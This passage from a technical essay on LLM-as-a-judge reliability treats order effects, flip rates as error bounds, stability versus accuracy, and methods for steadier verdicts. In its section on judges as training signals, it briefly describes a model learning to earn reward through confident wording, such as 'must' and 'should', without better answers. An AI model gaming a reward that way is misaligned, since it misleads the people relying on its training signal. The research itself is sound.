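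The researchers could have run a better test by swapping the two speeches within each stage and giving each version to half of a story's judges. This would have been simple because the models wrote each reply to a fixed point in the opponent's case, without using the opponent's actual words.

### The belief-adjustment model

Psychologists have long known that people sometimes give most weight to what they hear first, which they call primacy, and sometimes to what they hear last, which they call recency. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed a model that predicts when each will occur. A person starts with a belief and adjusts it as each new item arrives:

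S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k × [s(x_k) − R]

S_k is the person's belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1. s(x_k) is the strength of the item, R is the reference point the person compares it with, and w_k is the weight the person gives it. When people treat each item as counting for or against a claim, R is zero and the strength runs from −1 to 1.

An item against the claim gets a weight proportional to the current belief, S_(k−1), so it has more effect on someone who is confident that the claim is true. An item in favour gets a weight proportional to 1 − S_(k−1), so it has more effect on someone who doubts it. Hogarth and Einhorn call this a contrast effect.

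Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.5 that the library was open, then hears one argument of strength 0.6 for the claim and one of strength −0.6 against it. For simplicity, let the weights equal S_(k−1) and 1 − S_(k−1) exactly.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

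The last speaker wins in both orders. A person who answers YES when their belief is above 0.5 would say NO in the first order and YES in the second. With these weights, the two final beliefs differ by the product of the two strengths, here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, wherever the person starts. If both arguments favoured the same side, the order would make no difference.

This recency appears when people adjust their belief after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn expect something else when the material is short and simple and people give their opinion only at the end. In that case, people tend to anchor on the first item and make a single adjustment for everything that follows, which favours primacy. If the items are complex, people have to take them one at a time even when nobody asks for their opinion until the end, and recency returns. In a long series, people become less sensitive to new items as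 they go on, which pushes towards primacy. For evidence that points in both directions, the predictions are:

| Material | Opinion after each item | Opinion only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Towards primacy | Towards primacy |

The debates in Liu and colleagues' study had six speeches, and the judges gave one verdict at the end. The model predicts the first-speaker advantage that the study found if the speeches count as simple, but an advantage for the side that spoke last if they count as complex. The model is therefore hard to test on a debate unless the researchers decide beforehand how complex the speeches are. Asking some judges for an opinion after every speech would help, because the model then predicts that a short debate favors the side that spoke last, whether the speeches are simple or complex.

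## What stability and instability say about trusting a judge

When a judge gives different verdicts on two equivalent versions of a case, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. A tester can therefore find errors without knowing the correct answer to any case. Matching verdicts are weaker evidence about the judge's reliability, because a judge can make the same mistake on both versions.

### From a flip to an error

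The argument has three premises:

1. The two versions are equivalent.
2. One verdict is correct for both of them.
3. The judge gave them different verdicts.

If a judge answers YES to the library case when the lending log comes first and NO when the web page comes first, even someone who has never read the documents can tell that at least one of the answers is wrong.

Suppose a judge decides 100 cases in two versions each and flips on 20 of them. Each flip contains at least one wrong verdict, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, or 10%. In general, if e₁ and e₂ are the judge's error rates on the two versions and f is the flip rate,

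e₁ + e₂ ≥ f, so (e₁ + e₂)/2 ≥ f/2

The judge's error rate, averaged over the two versions, is at least half the flip rate. The error rate on a single version can be lower. For example, the judge could be right on every case under the first wording and wrong on all 20 flipped cases under the second.

If only two verdicts are possible, exactly one verdict in each flip is wrong. Any other errors come from cases where the judge was wrong both times. If w is the share of such cases,

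average error = f/2 + w

If a judge flips on 20% of cases, the share it gets wrong in both versions, w, can be anything from 0 to 80%, so its average error can be anything from 10% to 90%. If it never flips, its average error equals w, which can be from 0 to 100%. For example, a judge that answers NO to everything never flips, and its error rate is the share of cases that deserve a YES.

The tester doesn't need to subtract the judge's ordinary noise here, because a verdict that changed by chance was still wrong in one of the two runs. Even disagreement between runs on identical inputs sets a lower limit on the judge's error rate. In Weng and colleagues' safety tests, two identical runs of GPT-5.4-mini disagreed on 6.8% of cases. Assuming each case had one correct verdict, the model's average error rate across the two runs was at least 3.4%.

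Comparing more than two answers can reveal further contradictions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced SAGE, which has a judge compare six answers to each question, two at a time and in both orders, for a total of 30 verdicts. SAGE then counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. If the answers have a true ranking, at least that many verdicts must be wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged answers of similar quality, this minimum averaged 4.08 out of 30, or 13.6%. Its flip rate of 25% already implied an error rate of at least 12.5%, so checking the whole ranking raised the minimum by only about one percentage point.

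### When a premise fails

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if people can reasonably read two paraphrases differently, different answers to them aren't evidence of failure. A tester can allow for such pairs by subtracting their share of all pairs, q, from the flip rate, f. Even if the answer flipped on every one of them, the average error would still be at least (f − q)/2. If the flip rate is 20% and 7.6% of the pairs aren't equivalent, the minimum falls from 10% to 6.2%. If q is as large as f, the flips no longer establish any error.

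Another solution is to avoid paraphrases. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine judges by repeating the input, adding 64 random characters to the prompt, or swapping two opposing arguments. Random characters add no information about a case, so it is hard to dispute that the prompts with and without them are equivalent. Averaged over the three tests, the judges changed between 2% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 9% (Grok-4.1 Reasoning) of their verdicts, on cases chosen for their difficulty.

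Reordering the evidence fails as a test if the order carries information. Even when the tester has shuffled the documents at random, a judge may give the first one extra weight because it expects the most relevant document to come first. If the verdict then flips, one of the two verdicts is still wrong, but the judge may have reasoned well from a mistaken assumption about the order.

The second premise fails when a case has no agreed answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) covers essays from the Thai bar exam, including three answers on which the human examiners split. One examiner scored these answers only 1 to 2. Of the 23 model judges, 22 sided with the other two examiners, but that doesn't settle which examiner was right.

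When a judge picks a different winner in a divided appeal because the sides spoke in a different order, the facts, the law and the arguments are the same both times, so the reasons it gives can't fully explain why one side won. The change doesn't show that either verdict was mistaken. But the losing side can fairly complain that those reasons didn't settle the case, even if a careful human judge could have reached the same verdict.

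Philosophers have had a similar debate about people. In some experiments, people's choices change with the wording although the relevant information stays the same, and some philosophers conclude that moral intuitions are unreliable. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) replies that the evidence doesn't show them to be unreliable enough to cause a problem for moral philosophy. The size of the effect matters for model judges too, since a flip rate of 2% means an average error of at least 1%, while a rate of 40% means at least 20%.

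Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that earlier experiments gave each wording to a different group of people. Such experiments can't show how many people would change their own judgment, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had the same people judge both versions. Testing the same judge on both versions is easier with a model, because the tester can start a new conversation in which the model has no memory of the first version.

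### Close cases and honest uncertainty

One possible defence of the judge is that flips mostly happen in close cases, where even a good judge would be unsure. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) found some support for this. In the study, two of Google's Gemma 4 models compared 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality, seeing each pair in both orders. The larger model flipped on 16.6% of the pairs that people rated about equally, but on only 2.6% of those where people strongly favoured one argument.

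The smaller model's flip rate fell only from 35.1% to 22.7%. It still flipped on more than a fifth of the pairs that people found easy, so closeness between the two options can't explain all of its flips. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues attribute the rest to the model's limited ability.

*Jagged Judges* gives further evidence that some instability comes from the case. The researchers challenged each judge's verdict, for instance by claiming that three reviewers disagreed with it. The verdicts most likely to change were those on which the nine judges had initially disagreed. This disagreement predicted changes better than a judge's own instability did, with an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.42 for instability across repeated runs and 0.37 for instability when the arguments were swapped. These correlations are with changes of verdict, not with errors.

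Honest uncertainty explains a judge's errors but doesn't remove them. If a judge is rightly 50% sure of its verdict in each of 100 cases, about 50 of those verdicts will be wrong. Uncertainty also doesn't justify favouring an answer because of its position. A judge that picks the first answer whenever it is unsure gives that answer an advantage unrelated to its quality.

A single verdict can hide this uncertainty, because one run of the judge returns the same YES or NO whether its confidence was 55% or 99%. Allowing ties may not help. The larger Gemma model had that option but used it on only 0.4% of pairs, so its uncertainty showed up almost entirely as flipped verdicts.

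Hidden uncertainty does the most harm when someone acts on a single verdict, and less if the system reports a probability or sends unstable cases to a person.

### Checking consistency when nobody knows the answer

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) made an early argument for this kind of test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They asked how people could evaluate a model that outperformed them at a task. Even if nobody can supply the correct answers to two questions, people may know how those answers must be related. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one is wrong.

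"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" first applies the idea of comparing judgments on equivalent cases to chess, where programs play far better than people. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board can't change who is winning. Across 200,000 such positions, the program Leela Chess Zero changed its evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of cases. The check found rare but serious mistakes in a program that people can't correct move by move.

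The legal tests used two kinds of relation, the first of which was paraphrase. Fluri and colleagues trained a model to predict whether there had been a human rights violation in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase one fact in each of 500 cases and checked by hand that the meaning was unchanged. When they picked the fact at random, only predictions that started close to 50% flipped.

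Paraphrasing the fact to which the model gave most weight flipped half of the "no violation" predictions but only 7% of the "violation" predictions. A model with a low flip rate on random paraphrases can therefore still have a serious weakness that someone could find on purpose. The imbalance suggests that the model leaned towards finding a violation, although the paraphrases could also have made the key facts sound more serious.

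In the second test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. Fluri and colleagues then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse, for example by changing the number of past crimes. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. A worse record shouldn't help a suspect, so at least one of the two decisions must be wrong, even if nobody knows whether the suspect deserved bail.

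Fluri and colleagues warn that a model can pass such checks and still be wrong. They also acknowledge that they may have missed some paraphrases that people could read differently.

### Judges that are stable and wrong

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and repeated the inputs for 17 of them. Two judges had repeat reliability above 0.95 but also what the study counts as severe position bias (a score above 0.10). Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and a bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. Norman and colleagues call this combination a paradox, but repeating an input can't reveal a position bias because the order stays the same.

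The bias scores are hard to interpret. The study defines position bias as the distance between the first answer's share of wins and 50%. Without ties, this can't be more than half the flip rate, because each position gets one win when swapping the answers doesn't change the winner. Yet Qwen's bias score is slightly higher than its flip rate of 18.9%. Frequent ties could explain this, since they would lower the first answer's share of wins even if the judge favored neither position.

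A judge can be consistent across repeated runs and still be unreliable. On JudgeBench, Qwen's repeat reliability was 0.979, the highest of the 17 judges, but it flipped on 36.7% of pairs and got 35.5% of them wrong. Yagubyan notes that averaging repeated runs doesn't remove a position bias.

Other studies also found high repeat agreement in weak or inaccurate models. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), all 12 judges agreed with themselves at least 95.54% of the time over five runs, and small models such as Gemma 2 9B were steadier than GPT-4o. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three models to pick out genes that met a statistical threshold. They usually returned the same list each time, but some lists had no genes in common with the correct one.

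Different judges can also share a mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that a specialised decision model had made on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. Three language models gave the same wrong answer in 55.8% of their verdicts on these items, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

### Whether stability predicts accuracy

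SAGE compared the stability of 13 judges with their error rates on two labelled benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the wrong answer is written to look appealing. Judges with higher flip rates tended to make more errors. The rank correlation (1 would mean that the two rankings of judges matched exactly) was 0.802 on LLMBar and 0.890 on RewardBench 2. With only 13 judges, these figures are imprecise, and a rough 95% interval for the LLMBar correlation is 0.45 to 0.94.

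Norman and colleagues' JudgeBench results allow a similar comparison. The minimum error in this table is half the flip rate. The actual error comes from a separate run in which each judge saw each pair in one order.

| Judge | Repeat reliability | Flip rate | Minimum average error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
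| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.906 | 16.4% | 8.2% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.915 | 21.9% | 11.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.892 | 25.3% | 12.7% | 33.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 18.4% | 35.5% |

For these six judges, the minimum was between a quarter and just over half of the actual error. Across all 17 judges, the rank correlation between flip rate and error is about 0.89, close to SAGE's figures. Repeat reliability predicts accuracy much less well, with a correlation of about 0.35. That rises to about 0.62 without Qwen, so much of the difference comes from one unusual judge. Swapping the answers still predicts a judge's accuracy better than repeating the input does.

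These correlations compare different models, and a more capable model is likely to be both steadier and more accurate. They don't show that making a particular judge steadier will make it more accurate.

After De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas, reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed 6.6% of its verdicts, down from 14.3% before training. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a situation slightly more often. This result comes from one small model, though two variants of the training gave the same pattern.

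### What perturbation sensitivity adds

Stability might also help to find the particular verdicts that are likely to be wrong. Ba and colleagues developed a risk score for this called SCUR (Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk). Several judges vote on each item, and SCUR estimates the risk that the majority is wrong without using any correct labels. It combines three signals:

- how evenly the panel's estimated preference is divided
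- how uncertain the judges are, and how far each one departs from what the others' verdicts predict
- how much the judges' probabilities should shift when the answer order or the grading instruction changes, which the paper calls perturbation sensitivity

The table compares how well SCUR and the best of four simpler measures of uncertainty separated wrong verdicts from correct ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

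| Benchmark | Changes tested | SCUR | Best simpler measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Answer order | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.022 |
| LLMBar | Answer order and instruction | 0.654 | 0.640 | 0.014 |
| LLMEval² | Answer order and instruction | 0.632 | 0.603 | 0.029 |
| HaluEval | None | 0.732 | 0.728 | 0.004 |
| MMLU | None | 0.794 | 0.787 | 0.007 |

SCUR gained more on the three benchmarks that included such changes, which suggests that perturbation sensitivity helps. But the benchmarks differ in their questions and judges too. Each LLMBar test had only 83 items and each LLMEval² test only 40, so their gains are well within the variation between trials. Ba and colleagues don't report SCUR's results on the same items without the third signal, which would isolate that signal's contribution. One altered instruction, to reject any answer with a material error, may also change the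 correct verdict.

The third signal also estimates sensitivity rather than directly counting flips on the item. SCUR estimates an average effect of each change for the whole panel and for each judge, then calculates how much that effect would move the probabilities on a given item. A given shift in log-odds moves probabilities near 50% the most, so sensitivity is highest where the panel is closely divided, and the first signal already measures that division.

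The third signal, perturbation sensitivity, does add information about direction. If a panel tends to favour the first answer, a narrow win for the first answer is more doubtful than an equally narrow win for the second. In one Chatbot Arena item, all the judges chose the first answer, but the human label was for the second. The other two signals were unremarkable and alone would have given a risk score of about 0.58, but perturbation sensitivity was near its maximum and raised the score to 0.967. Ba and colleagues chose this item as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the signal catches such errors.

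A low risk score also doesn't guarantee that the panel will agree with the human label. On Chatbot Arena, the panel disagreed with the human label on 34.3% of all items and on 19.5% of the half that SCUR rated safest.

### Trust in a verdict, an average, a ranking and a training signal

The same flip rate can be acceptable in one use and unacceptable in another.

For someone relying on one verdict, a flip is a clear warning. A verdict that doesn't flip is more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on w, the share of cases the judge gets wrong both times. Suppose a judge answers YES or NO, flips on 20% of cases and has an average error of 20%. Then w is 10%, so 10 of every 80 stable verdicts are wrong, or 12.5%. If the average error were 40%, 30 of the 80 would be wrong, or 37.5%. The user can't tell from flips alone which situation applies.

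The larger Gemma judge's stable verdicts were less reliable on close pairs. When it chose the same argument in both orders, it agreed with people 80.4% of the time overall, but only 57.1% of the time on the closest pairs, which is little better than guessing.

Some verdicts also have to withstand an appeal, which rewording and reordering don't test. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest judge in *Jagged Judges* under trivial changes, but it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. Across the nine judges, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes caused by scripted challenges moved away from the correct label. But if a judge starts out right on 60% of hard yes-or-no cases, 60% of random verdict changes would also move away from the correct label, so these figures aren't clear evidence that the challenges damaged the judges' reasoning.

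An average score can be accurate even if many verdicts flip, as long as the errors cancel out. Errors that mostly go one way bias the average, and grading more cases doesn't remove that bias. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of answers and wrongly fails none, the pass rate will be ten points too high.

Even that kind of error can leave a ranking unchanged if it affects every model equally. A judge that adds ten points to every score keeps the models in the same order, but a judge that favours one model's writing style can move that model up the ranking even if its answers are no better.

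Three judges in *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) ranked seven experimental settings in the same order, although their scores for individual items differed by about 0.13 on average on one set of tasks. The ranking was more dependable than the individual scores, but three judges with the same bias would also agree on a ranking.

How far a judge's ranking can be trusted also depends on the gaps between competitors' scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini grade the same answers ten times. The uncertainty was small compared with the full range of scores, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models. *MÖVE* therefore recommends reading its ranking as broad tiers. In SAGE's tests, judges with higher flip rates tended to produce rankings with wider margins of error (correlation 0.64).

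A judge used as a training signal must meet a higher standard, because the model in training learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. The judge often has to choose between several answers from the same model, which are likely to be close in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped on 7.2% of pairs when SAGE used answers from six models of varying ability, but on 25.0% when all the answers came from one model.

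Random flips in a judge's verdicts make training slower and noisier, but only a stable mistake consistently pushes the model in one direction. If a judge reliably prefers confident wording, the model can earn more reward by sounding confident, even if its answers don't improve. A perfectly stable judge with that preference could be worse for training than a noisier judge without it.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment shows how this can happen. The model judged its own arguments in both orders, and the researchers scored every flip as a tie, so it couldn't earn reward through position alone. Its stable preferences still shaped the training. Of the style features the researchers measured, the reward most strongly favoured words such as "must" and "should", and the model came to use them much more. Its flip rate when judging other people's arguments also rose from 29.9% to 38.5%, even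 as its own moral verdicts became steadier.

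## How to get steadier verdicts, and what that does to the test

Most methods for getting steadier verdicts combine several verdicts on the same case, obtained by presenting the evidence in both orders, rewording the case or repeating the run. Others change the judge itself or let it decline to decide. Several of these methods guarantee a good result on a stability test even if the verdicts are poor.

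### Five procedures on the same 100 pairs

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is better. A tester runs every pair ten times with the better answer first and ten times with it second. These invented counts show how often the judge picked the better answer.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Better answer first | Better answer second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
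| Close, judge slightly prefers the better answer | 20 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Close, judge slightly prefers the worse answer | 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Misleading | 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On close pairs, the judge leans towards whichever answer comes first. In the misleading pairs, the worse answer sounds more confident, and the judge always picks it. Treating the counts as probabilities gives these expected results, rounded to whole pairs:

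| Procedure | Calls per pair | Right | Wrong | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, order chosen at random | 1 | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Majority of three runs in one random order | 3 | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as a tie | 2 | 66 | 14 | 20 |
| Both orders, average the probabilities | 2 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Both orders, disagreement goes to a person | 2, plus a person for 20 pairs | 86 | 14 | 0 |

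The majority vote takes three times as many runs and doesn't make the verdicts steadier here. It removes some randomness but not the judge's bias toward one position, so the flip rate between the two orders rises from 20% to 23%.

Counting each disagreement as a tie removes ten wrong verdicts and ten right ones. The numbers always match when the judge has to pick a winner, because each disagreement consists of one right verdict and one wrong one. If a tie earns half a point, the judge's expected score stays at 76. The rule usefully stops an answer from winning because of its position, but it doesn't make the judge any better at telling good answers from bad.

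Averaging does better because it uses the strength of each preference. For 20 of the close pairs, the average of 90% and 30% is 60%, so the better answer wins. For the other ten, the average is 40%, so the worse answer wins. Averaging takes two calls if the tester can read the probabilities directly, but estimating them from ten runs in each order would take 20.

The last row assumes that the person is always right. Even then, the verdicts on the ten misleading pairs stay wrong, because the judge gives the same verdict on each pair every time and so never passes it to the person.

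### Why a symmetric judge passes the swap test

Let f(X, Y) be the probability that a judge picks X when X comes first and Y second. Averaging over both orders gives X this probability of winning:

g(X, Y) = ½ [f(X, Y) + 1 − f(Y, X)]

Swapping the answers gives g(Y, X) = 1 − g(X, Y), so each answer keeps the same chance of winning whatever f is. A judge that always picks the first answer has f = 1 for every pair, so g is always ½, every pair is a tie, and the flip rate is zero. A judge that always picks the longer answer also has a flip rate of zero.

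Scoring each answer in a separate call and comparing the scores has the same effect, because each call contains only one answer and there is no order to swap. Any flips that remain under these procedures are ordinary noise.

A tester can still learn something by reporting the underlying judge's flip rate before the verdicts are combined and the share of ties afterwards. The tester can also try a change that the procedure doesn't average over. If a judge averages over five wordings, the tester can try a sixth. If it averages over every order of the documents, the tester can reword them. Controls that change the correct verdict also remain informative, because giving the same verdict to every version doesn't help a judge pass them.

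### Reading probabilities instead of one label

A language model assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it writes one. If the software reveals these probabilities, a tester can get them from the same call that returns the verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares using the judge's most likely score with using the average of all the scores, weighted by probability.

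The tests covered GPT-4o and three small open models, all now old, on two sets of answer pairs with human preferences. Using the judge's average score was more accurate than using its most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, mainly because the average produced fewer ties. Suppose a judge's most likely score for both answers is 7 out of 9, but its second choice is 8 for one answer and 6 for the other. The most likely scores tie, but the first answer has the higher average. When Llama 3.1 8B scored answers without explaining itself, its most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs in RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known preferred answer. On those tied pairs, the average scores were 69% accurate.

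The gain was larger when the judge compared two answers directly and the researchers combined both orders. Llama could answer A, B or tie. Choosing a verdict for each order and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench, with half a point for a tie. Adding up the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict raised this to 73.1% without any extra calls. Both methods give the same result when the two orders agree, so the whole gain came from pairs on which they disagreed. On the pairs that position bias had split, the judge still tended to give the better answer more probability across the two orders.

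Forcing a winner on these pairs raised the mean squared error, which penalises confident mistakes, from 0.240 to 0.265. Reporting the average preference as a number instead of picking a winner lowered the error to 0.222 with almost the same accuracy.

Probabilities are less useful after a judge has written out its reasoning. When GPT-4o chose between two answers on RewardBench, the average spread of its verdict probabilities was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanation had already settled the verdict. A different explanation might have led to the other answer, but the probabilities from one run don't show this, so the tester has to run the judge again.

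### Repeated runs and panels of judges

Voting corrects mistakes only if some of the voters get the case right. Let p be the judge's accuracy on yes-or-no cases and ρ the correlation between its errors on repeated runs. If ρ is 0, a mistake in one run doesn't make a mistake in the next any more likely, and if ρ is 1, the runs are always right or wrong together. Two runs disagree with probability

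2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

A judge with high repeat agreement therefore has a high ρ, unless it's almost always right or almost always wrong, and it gains little from a vote. Suppose p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.7. Two runs would agree about 90% of the time, but a majority of five runs would be right only about 81% of the time under the statistical model in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026). With independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time.

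Yang and colleagues audited eight judges, four from the Qwen 3 family and four from the Chinese company MiniMax. On LLMBar, ρ was 0.944 to 0.972 for panels of repeated Qwen runs and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen judge's accuracy was 46.3% with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, so making five times as many calls raised accuracy by about two points. If the errors had been independent, the majority of five runs would have been right only 43% of the time, because majority voting lowers accuracy when each run is right less than half the time.

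Mixing models from different families also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. Podkopaev (2026), in the Amazon article *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This can keep one model and its near-copies from dominating a panel. But two accurate judges also agree often, so the weights should ideally depend on shared errors, which can't be measured without some labelled cases.

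Using a stronger judge reduced position bias in the audit but didn't remove it. On LLMBar, the flip rate was 32.0% for the smallest Qwen judge and 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax judges. MiniMax-M2.7, the latest of the four, was at the top of that range. Yang and colleagues also compared accuracy between 18 pairs of neighbouring sizes or releases. Only two showed a reliable gain, both from the smallest Qwen judge to the next size up. A team that upgrades its judge should repeat the stability tests, because the upgrade may not improve accuracy or stability.

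### Errors that every version shares

Suppose a judge scores essays from 1 to 5 and gives long essays half a point too much under every wording. Each wording also adds its own error, which averages zero. If c is the shared error, v is the variance of the wording errors, and those errors are independent, averaging over k wordings leaves

mean squared error = c² + v/k

With c = 0.5 and v = 1, the error is 1.25 for one wording, 0.50 for four and 0.35 for ten. It stays above 0.25 however many wordings the tester uses. Adding wordings still makes the scores steadier, so the average looks more trustworthy than it is.

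In *Judging the Judges*, a comparison of nine ways to reduce bias, Soumik found a shared error of this kind in five judges. Position bias was at most 0.04, but bias towards a style of presentation was 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose. Showing the answers in both orders doesn't correct a preference for formatting, because the formatted answer benefits in each. Combining several remedies raised agreement with the reference labels by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This brought Flash to 71.0% agreement at about $0.001 per evaluation, and Sonnet to 69.5% at about $0.015.

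A panel can share an error too. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a project at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models that checked feedback. All of them recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time, but they were too willing to accept invalid feedback, so a majority vote among them would still be too lenient.

A small set of human labels can correct the resulting pass rate. Let t be the share of good answers that the judge passes, u the share of bad answers that it rejects, and π the true share of good answers. Then

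observed pass rate = tπ + (1 − u)(1 − π)

π = (observed pass rate + u − 1) / (t + u − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 96% of good answers and fails 60% of bad ones. If it passes 79.2% of all answers, the true share of good answers is (0.792 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.96 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.392/0.56 = 70%. In a related approach, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* used regression to estimate these two rates for each judge from five human-labelled datasets. The largest error in the final estimates was 1.2%, half that of the best panel of 14 models. This kind of correction fixes the average but not the individual verdicts, because it doesn't identify which passes were mistakes. It also assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on new material.

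### Reasoning before the verdict

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran three small Qwen 3 models with reasoning mode on and off. The results below are for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged over the four parts of RewardBench.

| Set-up | Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 1 | 79.1% |
| Combining three runs | 3 | 80.0% |
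| Seven solved examples in the prompt | about 8 | 83.6% |
| Reasoning mode | about 1.8 | 89.7% |

Reasoning also raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap, from 83.4% to 91.3%. On questions about mathematics and code, the share rose from 76.4% to 96.4%, while on easy chat questions it stayed at 95.3%. The judges' answers were partly random both with and without reasoning, so some of the verdicts changed by chance.

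On safety questions, a written scoring guide raised the same model's accuracy to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for reasoning, and used less computation. Even with reasoning, the smallest model scored below 50% on safety and on hard chat questions, which is worse than guessing.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that explanations often lowered accuracy. Their judges wrote a brief explanation, and the harm appeared mainly when the judges gave each answer a score. When Llama 3.1 8B chose directly between two answers, explaining first raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2%. Jayarao and colleagues also had their judges choose directly, and used models with a built-in reasoning mode.

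Asking for a particular style of reasoning may not make a judge consistent. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, showed judges a safety rule alone and then within a longer set of rules. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked advice about giving melatonin to a child as a violation when shown only that rule, but not when shown the full set. Prompts for structured reasoning didn't reliably fix such contradictions, but further training and clearer rules helped.

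### Training on swapped examples

A developer training a judge can show it each example in both orders, with the correct label moved to match. The trained judge then needs only one call per case. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) proposed this in *JudgeLM* as an alternative to judging each case twice and calling disagreement a tie. They regarded judging twice as a compromise that doubles the number of calls without making the judge more reliable.

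Their test used an old 7-billion-parameter model and 3,500 training examples labelled by GPT-4. Swapping lowered the flip rate from 26.6% to 21.1%, but agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%, so most of the added stability brought no added agreement. Training on 100,000 examples without swapping did better on both measures, with a flip rate of 17.4% and agreement of 83.7%. Labelling that many examples cost about $4,000.

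Training a judge on swapped answers doesn't guarantee that it will give the same verdict in both orders, so the swap test is still useful. But because the training used the same change as the test, a lower flip rate could mean only that the judge has learned to handle swaps. Reordering the evidence or rewording the answers would better show whether it has become steadier in general.

### Freezing the evidence before the verdict

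It might seem that a judge would be less sensitive to order if it had to write down the evidence first and base its verdict only on that record. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested this on 1,500 pairs of answers with known human preferences, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The judges followed four procedures:

- Standard judging asks for an analysis and a verdict in one call.
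- Structured judging asks for criteria and exact evidence as well, still in one call.
- The evidence lock uses one call to record the evidence without choosing a winner. A second call sees only that record and gives the verdict.
- The pointwise lock assesses each answer in a separate call, and a third call compares the two assessments.

| Procedure | Calls | Agreement with people: Claude, GPT-5 | Flip rate: Claude, GPT-5 |
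|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 75.3%, 75.8% | 10.9%, 8.3% |
| Structured | 1 | 76.0%, 75.6% | 9.4%, 7.9% |
| Evidence lock | 2 | 71.7%, 70.0% | 18.9%, 15.9% |
| Pointwise lock | 3 | 67.3%, 69.2% | 18.6%, 12.7% |

Asking for evidence did not make verdicts less steady, but making the verdict depend on a frozen record (the evidence lock) roughly doubled the flip rate compared with structured judging. Claude also wrote more under the evidence lock, averaging 4,183 tokens per verdict compared with 1,279 under standard judging.

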